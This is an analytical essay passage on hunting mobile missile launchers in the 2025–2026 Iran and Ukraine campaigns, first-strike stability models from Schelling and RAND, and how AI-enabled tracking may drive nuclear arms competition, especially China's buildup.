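In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and hunted its missile launchers to limit Iran's retaliation. Israel had prepared much more thoroughly than the coalition in 1991. It had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled attack drones into the country. It also won control of the air quickly, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026).

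Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS reports that Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the next ones. The fall in missile fire was publicly visible, but the count of destroyed launchers comes from Israel itself.

The Israeli figures imply that Iran had about 360 launchers before the campaign and 240 after it. But Israel later estimated that Iran had about 500 mobile and fixed launchers when the next war began eight months after the campaign, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). Either Iran doubled its force in those eight months, the two estimates cover different kinds of launcher, or at least one of them was badly wrong.

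Agents on the ground can help most where satellites are weak. An informant who knows which tunnel a missile unit uses can save the attacker from searching a whole road network. A drone hidden near that tunnel can arrive in minutes, while an aircraft might need hours. Such operations strengthen both the find and engage links, but they take years to arrange, and the defender will look for other agents after the first attack.

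Ukraine relied even more on such preparation when it attacked Russia's long-range bombers the same month. Its security service spent 18 months planning the operation, then launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia. Ukraine wanted to weaken a bomber force that had been firing cruise missiles at its cities.

Ukraine said it had hit about 40 aircraft. Some of these were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia will struggle to replace. CSIS cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of the strategic bombers that were fit to fly. A few days after the attack, American officials told Reuters they estimated that Ukraine had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them. If the 70 percent figure assumes 40 hits, 20 hits would mean about 35 percent.

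The bombers were parked in the open, and Ukraine launched its drones from trucks so close that the bombers' crews had almost no time to take off. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost radio contact and used AI to continue along a planned route, so AI helped at the engage link of the kill chain. But the attack's success depended mainly on getting the trucks into position uninspected.

### Iran in 2026

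The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 7 April. One of President Trump's declared aims was to destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). Israel alone carried out more than 4,700 strikes on the missile programme in the first two weeks (JNS, *‘Roaring Lion’: 7,600 strikes in Iran and 1,100 in Lebanon*, 2026).

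Early results looked decisive. By 4 March the Israeli military said it had disabled about 300 Iranian launchers in more than 1,600 sorties, according to Dawn's *Israel army claims dismantled around 300 Iranian missile launchers since Saturday* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Iran fired 100 missiles on the first day but only about a dozen a day a week later. The White House called Iran's missile capacity "functionally destroyed".

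American intelligence was less optimistic. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported its estimate for CNN in early April, and Ynet News' *US intelligence* reported it alongside a lower Israeli estimate. Two later American estimates appeared in May, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) and *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

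| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Share of launchers remaining | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 March | Israeli military | 25% | The Jerusalem Post |
| 11 March | Israeli military | 32% (160 of 500) | The Algemeiner |
| Early April | Israeli military officials | About 25% | Ynet News |
| Early April | US intelligence | About 50% | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early May | US intelligence | 70–75% of mobile launchers | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

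Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a loss. Israel left out launchers buried under rubble, while the American count in April may have included them. By May, Iran had also had time to dig some of them out.

Iran keeps many of its launchers and missiles in tunnels. The Pentagon had a limited supply of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so it often tried to seal the tunnel entrances rather than destroy everything inside. By early May Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile sites. Crews sometimes restored bombed bunkers within hours, and Iranian decoys left American intelligence unsure how many launchers the strikes had destroyed, according to *Iran Scrambling To Restore Bombed Missile Bunkers Within Hours After Being Struck* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report.

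The campaign therefore broke down mainly at the engage and assess links. The attackers knew where many of the tunnels were and could hit the entrances, but they couldn't reliably destroy the launchers inside or tell which ones would return to use. They did suppress Iran's missile fire. *The Jerusalem Post* attributed this to poor coordination and a shortage of working launchers, which kept Iran from firing the 100 missiles a day it had planned.

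Estimates of the number of missiles were also inconsistent. In early April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left. In November, American intelligence put the total at 1,500 to 2,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Iran can build about 50 ballistic missiles a month, so seven months of production would have added only about 350. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the first left out many buried missiles.

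American officials had low confidence even in the November estimate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". After bombing Iran for more than five weeks, the United States still couldn't estimate the number of Iranian missiles to within 1,000.

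### AI in targeting

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said image-recognition software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore said a person checked each step.

Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, about 10 percent of them in error. The Israeli military disputed this account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the officers were right, the 10 percent figure covers only false alarms, not any militants the program missed.

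The published counts from Iran don't separate launchers found by software from those found by analysts or agents, so they can't be used to measure AI's contribution. But finding targets faster would not have solved the main problems there. Software can't make a bomb penetrate deeper, and striking more targets uses up weapons sooner. The United States fired about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Tomahawks during the war, about ten times as many Tomahawks as it buys in a year.

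### From a conventional hunt to a disarming strike

The greatest difference between these campaigns and a disarming strike is time. The attackers in Iran had 38 days and could treat a fall in missile fire as a success. If the 100 missiles Iran fired on the first day had carried nuclear warheads, the campaign would have failed that day.

The most favourable claim, Israel's highest figure of 75 percent of launchers destroyed, is still far below what a disarming strike needs. If an attacker had an independent 75 percent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have a 6 percent chance of destroying all 10 launchers in a force of that size, and a 0.3 percent chance of destroying all 20 in a force twice as large.

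Controlling the air is also harder against a major nuclear power. Aircraft and drones over Iran could wait for a launcher to appear, but CSIS points out that the United States could not count on doing this in a war with China. It concludes that damage limitation remains very difficult despite the successes of 2025.

However, a state planning a nuclear strike would prepare harder and accept greater risks. It could use nuclear warheads, which could do far more damage to tunnels. It would also concentrate its effort in the first blow, when surprise helps most. By Israel's own figures, about 300 Iranian launchers were out of action on 4 March and 340 on 11 March. Similarly, Long and Green report that Israel destroyed most of Hezbollah's longest-range rockets on the first day of the 2006 Lebanon war.

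This suggests that an attacker can do great damage while the weapons are still where it expects them, but it is much weaker evidence that the attacker could destroy the rest. A launcher that its crew digs out six hours later is a small problem in a long conventional campaign, but with a nuclear missile it could still destroy a city.

Ukraine's attack shows that secret preparation is possible even inside a nuclear-armed state. But its trucks only had to get close to a few airfields whose locations were publicly known. Covering launchers that scatter into forests would take many more hidden teams, and the defender might discover one of them. If an attacker hid 50 teams for a year, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of discovery every month, the chance that all stayed hidden would be about 0.2 percent. A single discovery could lead the defender to move its launchers or conclude that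 an attack was coming.

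## When does a vulnerable deterrent tempt someone to strike first?

The hunts in Iraq and Iran suggest that even a well-prepared disarming strike would leave some weapons intact. That should deter a leader who can still choose peace, but it may not deter one who expects the enemy to attack within hours. That leader is choosing between two nuclear wars, and waiting to be hit first looks worse than striking first.

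### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem for the RAND Corporation in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) describes a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

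Schelling wanted to know whether such fear could keep growing between two calm, rational opponents. In the simplest version of his model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, both get 0. Peace is the best result for both sides, so neither has a reason to attack unless it fears the other will. Schelling then added a probability P that the other side will attack anyway, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident.

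If a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and costs the victim h, waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph on average, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

P < 1 − h

When h is 0.5, each side can tolerate any chance of attack below 50 percent. If better tracking of enemy launchers raised h to 0.9, the limit would fall to 10 percent.

Schelling found that the fear takes hold suddenly, when P crosses the limit, rather than building up gradually. If P is below the limit for both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so the fear does not grow. If P is above the limit for even one side, that side attacks, and the other works this out and attacks too. Tracking could therefore improve for years without changing a leader's decision, until a small further gain crossed the limit.

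### The cost of going first and the cost of going second

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, led a RAND team that turned this idea into a way of comparing real nuclear forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) argued that deterrence was too easy a test. Analysts usually compared the outcome of attacking with the outcome of staying at peace, and by that standard a nuclear attack is never worthwhile. Kent's team instead compared the outcome of striking first with the outcome of waiting and risking an enemy first strike.

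Kent and Thaler developed the measure in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They calculated each side's cost of a nuclear war as

C = D(own) + 0.3 × [1 − D(enemy)]

where D is the share of what a country values, such as its people and industry, that the war destroys. The second term counts damage that a side fails to inflict on its enemy. The weight of 0.3 reflects a judgement that leaders care more about protecting their own country, and users of the method can change it. The index of first-strike stability is then

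[C(first) / C(second)] for one side × [C(first) / C(second)] for the other

An index of 1 means neither side gains anything by striking first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could do so without losing anything.

The same ratio gives a simple threshold. Suppose peace costs nothing and a leader thinks there is a probability p that the enemy will attack. Waiting costs p × C(second) on average, while striking costs C(first). Striking first pays only if

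p > C(first) / C(second)

If a leader expected a loss of 80 from striking first and 100 from being struck first, the leader would have to be more than 80 percent sure that an attack was coming to prefer striking first. If better tracking cut the loss from striking first to 20, because few enemy missiles would survive to retaliate, that threshold would fall to 20 percent.

The full cost formula shows what happens to the defender. If the side that strikes first destroys 80 percent of what the other values, and retaliation destroys 60 percent of what the striker values, the formula gives a cost of 0.66 for striking first and 0.92 for going second. Each side's threshold is then 72 percent. The next table compares this case with ones in which better tracking cuts the damage from retaliation to 15 percent.

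| Situation | Attacker's threshold | Defender's threshold | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' weapons survive well | 72% | 72% | 0.51 |
| Only the attacker can track enemy weapons | 23% | 63% | 0.14 |
| Both sides can track enemy weapons | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |

In the second row, the defender is slightly more inclined to strike first, although its own weapons are no better. Going second is now worse for the defender because it would suffer the same damage and could do little in return.

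The index can mislead because it combines two thresholds in one number. Thresholds of 20 and 80 percent, which mean that one government is strongly tempted, give the same index of 0.16 as two thresholds of 40 percent, which mean that both are moderately tempted. The index can also come close to 1 when one country has an excellent missile defence and the other has none. Striking first then makes little difference to either country, but only because the one without a defence is helpless.

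In 1988, Kent's team found no undue instability between the American and Soviet forces. They also warned that cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, which depended more on the types of weapon and how each side based them than on the totals. For example, retiring missile submarines while keeping the same number of vulnerable silos would leave each side with a smaller arsenal that was easier to disarm.

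Kent and Thaler's *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) found that nationwide missile defences also generally eroded stability. Suppose a country can intercept ten missiles and its enemy has 100. If the enemy strikes first with all of them, 90 get through. If the country strikes first and destroys all but ten, it may intercept every missile fired back. A limited defence is therefore most valuable to the side that attacks first.

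### What the threshold leaves out

A leader can't know in advance how great the loss from striking first will be. Suppose advisers promise it will be 20, but the leader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the tracking has failed and the loss will be 90. The average loss is then 48, so the threshold rises from 20 to 48 percent. Wu thinks China's deterrent relies on this kind of doubt.

Peace may also have a cost, for example if a government is losing a conventional war and expects to fall. If peace costs K, the threshold becomes

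p > [C(first) − K] / [C(second) − K]

With the original losses of 80 and 100, a peace that brings a loss of 60 lowers the threshold from 80 to 50 percent. With better tracking, a peace that brings a loss of only 10 lowers it from 20 to 11 percent. A leader who would not consider a first strike in an ordinary year might therefore consider one during a military defeat.

The formula includes only two choices, but a real leader can also send submarines to sea, scatter bombers, negotiate or give way. Many leaders would refuse to kill millions of people on a suspicion, or would expect their officers and allies to abandon them if they did. If a leader counted these objections as 50 extra points against striking first, the threshold would rise from 20 to 70 percent. Others would rule out a first strike whatever the consequences, which this kind of formula cannot represent.

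Emotion can also push leaders toward striking first. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, modelled leaders who might strike out of desperation or fatalism. A leader who has decided that war is inevitable has in effect set p close to 100 percent, so almost any advantage in going first is enough to tempt them to strike.

Other nuclear powers also complicate the comparison. Melvin Best and Jerome Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, extended the measure to every possible coalition of major nuclear states. A third country can make a first strike more attractive by joining it, or less attractive because an attacker that uses most of its warheads on one rival may be left exposed to another.

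### From vulnerability to war

A vulnerable deterrent can lead to a first strike most directly by tempting the other side to attack it. A government convinced that an attack is coming needs only to believe that it would lose much less by going first, even if its strike wouldn't destroy all of the enemy's weapons. This is why Loss worries about AI that makes counterforce "good enough".

For a weak state, firing its missiles as soon as it felt vulnerable would make little sense, even though strategists often describe the defender's position as "use them or lose them". Suppose a nuclear war would destroy 95 percent of what the state values, whoever struck first. It could destroy 40 percent of what its enemy values by striking first, but only 2 percent if it waited to be attacked. Kent and Thaler's formula rates striking first at 1.13 and waiting at 1.24, where higher is worse. The state would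 therefore have to be almost certain of an attack, putting the probability above 91 percent, before striking first made sense. It is more likely to look for ways to retaliate faster or to make its retaliation harder to stop, which carry dangers of their own.

#### Launch on warning and false alarms

A defender that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may rely on launch on warning. Schelling showed that when leaders depend on an imperfect warning system, each side's fear of attack increases the other's. As with sonar, making such a system less likely to miss an attack makes it more likely to raise a false alarm. A worried leader accepts weaker evidence before firing, which makes a mistaken launch more likely and gives the opponent a good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

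In one symmetrical version of the model, the two sides would do best to agree to have no warning systems. This result depends on the assumption that each side responds to an alarm by attacking. A state that used warning only to get its bombers into the air and its leaders to safety would gain most of the benefit with much less of the danger.

How much a leader should trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a system is 1,000 times as likely to raise an alarm on a day when missiles are coming as on a day when they aren't. In peacetime, a leader who puts the chance of an attack that day at one in a million should raise that estimate to only about 0.1 percent after an alarm. In a crisis, a leader who starts at 1 percent should raise it to about 91 percent. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack.

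In September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer who believed that the enemy could cripple the country's command system with a few accurate weapons would have found that reasoning less convincing.

AI could reduce false alarms by checking one sensor against another faster than people can. But developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train or test it on. If AI also helped an adversary hunt a country's launchers, that country would have a stronger reason to act on a doubtful warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended guarding against the dangers of false alarms with a force that could survive an attack, because its owner can wait to see whether the alarm is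 real.

#### Delegated authority

If the defender fears that an attack would kill its leaders or cut their communications, it can allow commanders to fire on their own in certain circumstances. This makes a strike on the leadership less useful but lets more people decide to fire. Schelling observed that an officer with delegated authority may not be able to reach the decision a president would have made after consulting others. If 50 commanders had such authority and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of misjudging a crisis and firing, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 5 percent.

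#### Dispersal that looks like preparation

Sending launchers into the field protects them, but crews preparing to attack would also disperse them. The prospect of dispersal gives an adversary considering a first strike a reason to decide before the launchers leave. For example, the adversary might be able to destroy 90 of 100 launchers in their garrisons this morning but only 40 in the forests tonight. Surveillance that detects the first signs of departure would give it more time to act.

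Kent's team nevertheless recommended that both superpowers treat early dispersal as stabilising. Once the launchers have dispersed, an attacker gains less by striking first, and the defender has less to fear from waiting. The danger lies mainly in the hours when the launchers are leaving. The team therefore preferred forces that are already safe day to day, such as submarines at sea, to forces that become safe only if leaders act in time.

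#### Conventional war that reaches nuclear forces

Two countries could also threaten each other's nuclear weapons without meaning to. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American aircraft hunting conventionally armed DF-26s might destroy a nuclear-armed one. A submarine sent into the South China Sea to sink warships might come across a missile submarine. The defender would see its nuclear force shrinking and might not believe the losses were accidental. AI could increase the danger because software that finds one kind of launcher quickly will often find the other kind too.

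The defender's response could then alarm the attacker. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state in a crisis might attack satellites to open gaps in surveillance so that its launchers could move, and called this provocative. If the attack also damaged satellites that watch for missile launches, the other side might conclude that it was about to lose its warning of a nuclear strike.

Limited nuclear use could also lead to a disarming strike. Gavin (2026) recounts in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling sent President John F. Kennedy a memo during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should do so mainly to raise the risk for Moscow, and only secondarily to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that the Soviet Union might answer three weapons with six, and the United States would then use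 twelve. He expected that sooner or later someone would decide that striking first offered the real advantage.

### The case that vulnerability is not enough

No country has attempted a disarming strike, even with a large advantage. American officials discussed a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces during the Berlin crisis, as Loss notes, and the US Navy later tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success, but no president ordered an attack. The record shows that vulnerability alone doesn't cause war. But nuclear states have had few serious crises with each other, so the record is weaker evidence of what a leader would do in a crisis worse than any so far.

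Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a leader would have little reason to trust a disarming strike even if AI had improved every part of it. The whole operation, like the malware, would be untested, because the attacker couldn't rehearse it against the real targets. A single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's estimate, so missing one submarine could deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

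Any weapons that survive a first strike could do severe damage in retaliation, and because a disarming strike can't be tested beforehand, a leader has reason to doubt any lower estimate of that damage. This argument is strong for an attacker calmly deciding whether to disarm a large nuclear power. It is weaker if the target has a small arsenal without submarines, or if a leader already expects to be attacked and only wants to reduce the damage. It also doesn't rule out most of the defender's dangerous responses, since a false alarm can start a war even if the other side never thought a disarming strike would work.

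Supporters of damage limitation go further and argue that some vulnerability on the other side is useful. Loss reports their argument that superior nuclear forces reduce the harm to a state if war comes and may also give it an advantage in resolve during a crisis, because both sides know it would suffer less. This advantage matters most to the United States, which promises to defend distant allies. A threat to risk nuclear war for an ally is more believable if the war would do less harm to the country making the threat.

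The bargaining advantage comes from the same difference in expected damage that makes a first strike tempting. A rival that expects to lose a crisis may avoid starting one, but it has more reason to loosen its launch rules if one begins anyway. Damage limitation could therefore make crises rarer but more dangerous. Gavin notes that Schelling recommended both mutual vulnerability, to make war less likely, and the deliberate use of risk to coerce opponents. The United States pursued both, although they often conflict.

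### Does belief matter more than capability?

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, argued that even modest improvements in tracking could be destabilising. A tracking system can alarm a rival just by seeming capable, and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. This is compatible with Geist's later view, in his book on AI and deception, that AI favours the hider, because a government can have well-hidden weapons and still fear that they aren't hidden well enough.

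How much a modest improvement reduces the damage an attacker would suffer in retaliation depends on how many weapons survive. Kent and Thaler assumed that the first warheads to arrive do the most damage and that each later one adds less. Cutting the survivors from 50 to 40 would therefore make little difference to the attacker's losses, while cutting them from 12 to 2 could make a great difference. As far as those losses are concerned, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reassurance is more convincing when the arsenal under attack is large, and Geist and Lohn's warning is more convincing when it is small.

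A leader deciding whether to strike first has to estimate every number in the threshold, and the two sides' estimates may differ. The actual capability matters once someone has ordered the strike.

| Attacker thinks it can nearly disarm the defender | Defender thinks it is vulnerable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accidents unrelated to tracking |
| No | Yes | Defender launches on a false alarm or delegates authority too widely |
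| Yes | No | Attacker strikes while the weapons are still in their garrisons |
| Yes | Yes | Each side expects the other to strike and hurries to act first |

Existing AI could most easily bring about the situation in the second row, because the defender only has to be unable to rule out that the attacker can track every launcher. A wrong belief on the attacker's side would probably cause more deaths, because it could lead to a deliberate strike that left many of the defender's weapons intact. But the attacker would have to trust its tracking system enough to risk the country's survival on it, while the defender might change its launch rules on a suspicion.

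### The problem of secrecy

Suppose an attacker finds a way to track every launcher. If it keeps this secret, the defender will resist its threats as firmly as before, because it doesn't know its position has weakened. If the attacker reveals the breakthrough, the defender can change its launchers' routes, jam the sensors or send more launchers into hiding. To coerce the defender, the attacker has to convince it that the launchers can be tracked, without revealing how. Listing where each launcher was at noon last Tuesday would be convincing, but it would also show the defender's investigators which movements to study.

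A secret breakthrough is therefore useful mainly for fighting a war, and it may not last. If the defender had a 20 percent chance each year of discovering the breakthrough or defeating it by accident, the attacker would have about even odds of keeping it for three years. A leader who believed war was coming sooner or later might prefer to fight while the advantage lasted, but a leader who expected peace to continue would have no reason to start a nuclear war over a fading advantage.

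A government could hint that its AI had found the enemy's missiles, hoping to gain influence without revealing how. The defender wouldn't know which sensor to counter, but it could still scatter its forces and shorten its launch procedures. Those changes would make the boasting government less safe, even if its claim were false.

Schelling saw that a state may benefit from being less able to surprise its opponent, as long as the opponent can see this. If a surprise attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, the limit on tolerable fear rises from 1 − h to 1 − Qh. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business. A partner can inspect a padlock, but a state that showed its opponent the limits of its tracking software would help the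 opponent hide, and the opponent couldn't be sure it had seen the best version.

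## How do fears about survivability drive arms competition, and what could restrain it?

A government has to choose its weapons years before it might need them, without knowing how well its opponent will be able to track them by then. It has good reason to build more than it needs, because overestimating the threat wastes money but underestimating it may mean losing its deterrent. The opponent can't be sure what the new weapons are for, so it has good reason to respond. Political scientists call this a security dilemma.

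### What a worried state can do

Some ways of protecting a deterrent threaten the opponent much more than others. Suppose a defender has 100 silos, each holding a single-warhead missile, and the attacker would aim two warheads at each silo. The defender then triples its arsenal to 300 warheads. If it does this by building 200 more silos, the attacker needs 600 warheads instead of 200. If it puts three warheads on each existing missile, the attacker still needs only 200, and the defender loses three warheads with each silo destroyed, so it has much more to lose by waiting to launch.

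| Response | What it does for the defender | How the opponent is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads on each missile | Makes each surviving missile more destructive | Alarming, because the extra warheads are most useful in a first strike |
| More silos | Forces the attacker to use more warheads | Alarming in large numbers, because every silo might be full |
| More mobile launchers | Gives the attacker more targets to track | Less alarming, though they are hard to count |
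| More submarines at sea | Adds the weapons that are hardest to find | Mostly reassuring, unless they patrol close enough to strike with little warning |
| Tunnels and decoys | Hide weapons or waste the attacker's warheads | Mostly reassuring, though tunnels may hide extra missiles |
| Faster launch | Gets silo missiles away before the attack lands | Alarming, because a false alarm could start a war |
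| Attacks on sensors | Open gaps in which weapons can move | Very alarming, because they could be the start of a first strike |

States can prepare to attack sensors long before a crisis. An analysis by a US naval college professor, reported by Military Times, found that Chinese experts see several weaknesses in the American undersea surveillance system. States may also attack sensors for reasons unrelated to protecting a nuclear deterrent. Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

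Even the United States, which has the best sensors, can worry about whether its own deterrent would survive. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could expose American missile submarines. The report proposed that the United States build mobile launchers as insurance.

### China's build-up

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. Since March 2020 it has been building 320 silos in three northern desert fields, and it is adding 30 more in mountains farther south. Altogether it has about 475 launchers for land-based missiles that can reach the continental United States, and more than 300 may have missiles assigned. Nearly all the warheads are probably in storage, away from the launchers.

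The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Reaching that number from 620 in 2026 would take about 95 new warheads a year, which Kristensen and colleagues think is feasible but uncertain. They can match the Pentagon's figure for today's arsenal only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos, but commercial satellite images show no widespread loading. American forecasts have been badly wrong before. A 1984 forecast predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s.

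Empty silos could still protect China's missiles. If the United States didn't know which of the 350 silos were full, it would need 700 warheads to aim two at each. The MX shelters would have worked the same way. But American planners who can't identify the empty silos may assume that all 350 hold missiles, and build more warheads in response.

### Chinese fears about American AI

Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the *New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies in an article published on 23 November 2026. Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help the United States find, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from the traditional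 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

Cutting a 15-minute decision to 90 seconds would seriously reduce the time a mobile launcher has to move before a missile arrives. With a 30-minute missile flight, the area the launcher could be in would shrink from about 2,830 square kilometres to 1,390, halving the number of warheads needed to cover it.

Faster American decisions would not by themselves shorten the time Chinese leaders have to respond after a launch, because the missiles would take just as long to arrive. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) presents the 90 seconds as the time left for decisions in a nuclear crisis generally, which goes beyond what the two researchers wrote. Their estimate is also a forecast about software, and a president could still take as long as the situation allowed.

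The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but weaker evidence of what their government believes. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, notes that the review contains no official Chinese statement and does not show that AI can already locate hidden or mobile missiles. Military researchers may also stress threats that justify their own programmes. An earlier *New York Times* article used dozens of Chinese military texts to suggest a possible major shift in nuclear doctrine. In *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article*, the Union of Concerned Scientists checked those texts and found little evidence of such a shift.

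Some of the Chinese studies also warn against relying on AI. Two military institutes examined how AI could amplify false data in a crisis. Other studies look at how AI could help Chinese missiles get past enemy defences. If American planners read those studies the way Chinese planners read American ones, they too will find reasons to build more.

### Does survivability explain the build-up?

China put its three desert silo fields out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that it wants to protect the missiles there. It has also launched early-warning satellites, probably five by early 2025, and practised firing quickly under attack. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile unit learned that an enemy strike would hit it in five minutes, and its commander ordered the crew to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. Silos make more sense with such warning and practice,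 because few missiles still in the ground would survive an accurate American strike.

The size of the arsenal is harder to interpret. If a state wants W warheads to reach their targets, its opponent can intercept D, and a share s of its arsenal would survive a first strike, it needs about

N = (W + D) / s

The table shows the arsenal needed for 30 warheads to get through. The middle column assumes that 64 American interceptors, fired four per warhead, stop all 16 warheads they engage.

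| Share that survives a first strike | No missile defence | Defence stops 16 warheads | Defence stops 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 920 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 300 | 460 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 60 | 92 | 260 |

An arsenal of 620 or even 1,000 warheads could therefore belong either to an ambitious state or to a cautious one that expects to lose almost all of them. The formula also shows why concealment is so valuable, because raising the surviving share from 5 to 10 percent saves as many warheads as doubling the arsenal would.

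Other motives probably contributed. In December 2012, less than three weeks after becoming China's leader, Xi Jinping told the generals in charge of its missiles that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power". According to The Japan Times (2024), Xi also told them to plan for "military intervention by a powerful enemy". A larger arsenal could discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, whether or not the old one could have survived a first strike.

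Fears about survivability also don't explain some of the new weapons well. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which the accurate DF-26 missile could carry. Such weapons are better suited to limited strikes in the region than to retaliation against American cities. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* argues that each country is reacting to fear that the other will use nuclear weapons first, and that more openness about short-range weapons would help.

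Fear of AI cannot have been the main cause of China's buildup at the start. Concern about tracking did predate the silos, since researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. But Xi's speech came even earlier, and the AI systems of 2020 were far weaker than today's. Fear of AI better explains why China might keep building and might refuse limits. Kristensen and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less anxious about its survival and less likely to overreact.

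### Reactions to Golden Dome

Russia and China condemned Golden Dome as destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025, less than four months after President Trump ordered it. Both had begun preparing for better American defences years earlier. President Vladimir Putin announced the Poseidon torpedo in 2018, and China started its silo fields in 2020. Golden Dome can't have caused these programmes, but it gives both countries a reason to continue them.

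A defence that worked only against small attacks could still have a large effect on a vulnerable arsenal. In the table, a state that expects 5 percent of its warheads to survive needs 320 more to make up for 16 interceptions, while one that expects half to survive needs only 32 more. Chinese planners also have to decide how much to build long before anyone knows whether Golden Dome will work or Congress will pay for it.

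### Other nuclear rivalries

Pakistan's response to missile defence is a clearer case. Su and colleagues report that it has worked on putting several warheads on a single medium-range missile, partly because India is improving its defences with AI. India has put some of its Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which would let it keep nuclear warheads attached. It has also discussed buying a long-range warning radar from Russia. Some analysts see India's steps as preparation for launch on warning, although nobody has directly linked them to AI.

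India and Pakistan are so close that speed already matters more for them than for the United States and China. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistani targets, including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan could use AI to make that judgement faster, but it would have almost no time to correct a mistake.

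Arsenals can also grow for reasons unrelated to fears about survivability, as in France. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for more French nuclear weapons to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

### The cost-exchange ratio

When one side adds weapons and the other tries to cancel them out, the result depends partly on which side pays more. The cost-exchange ratio compares the attacker's cost of neutralising one more weapon with the defender's cost of adding it:

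R = (number of interceptors needed × price of each) / price of the added missile

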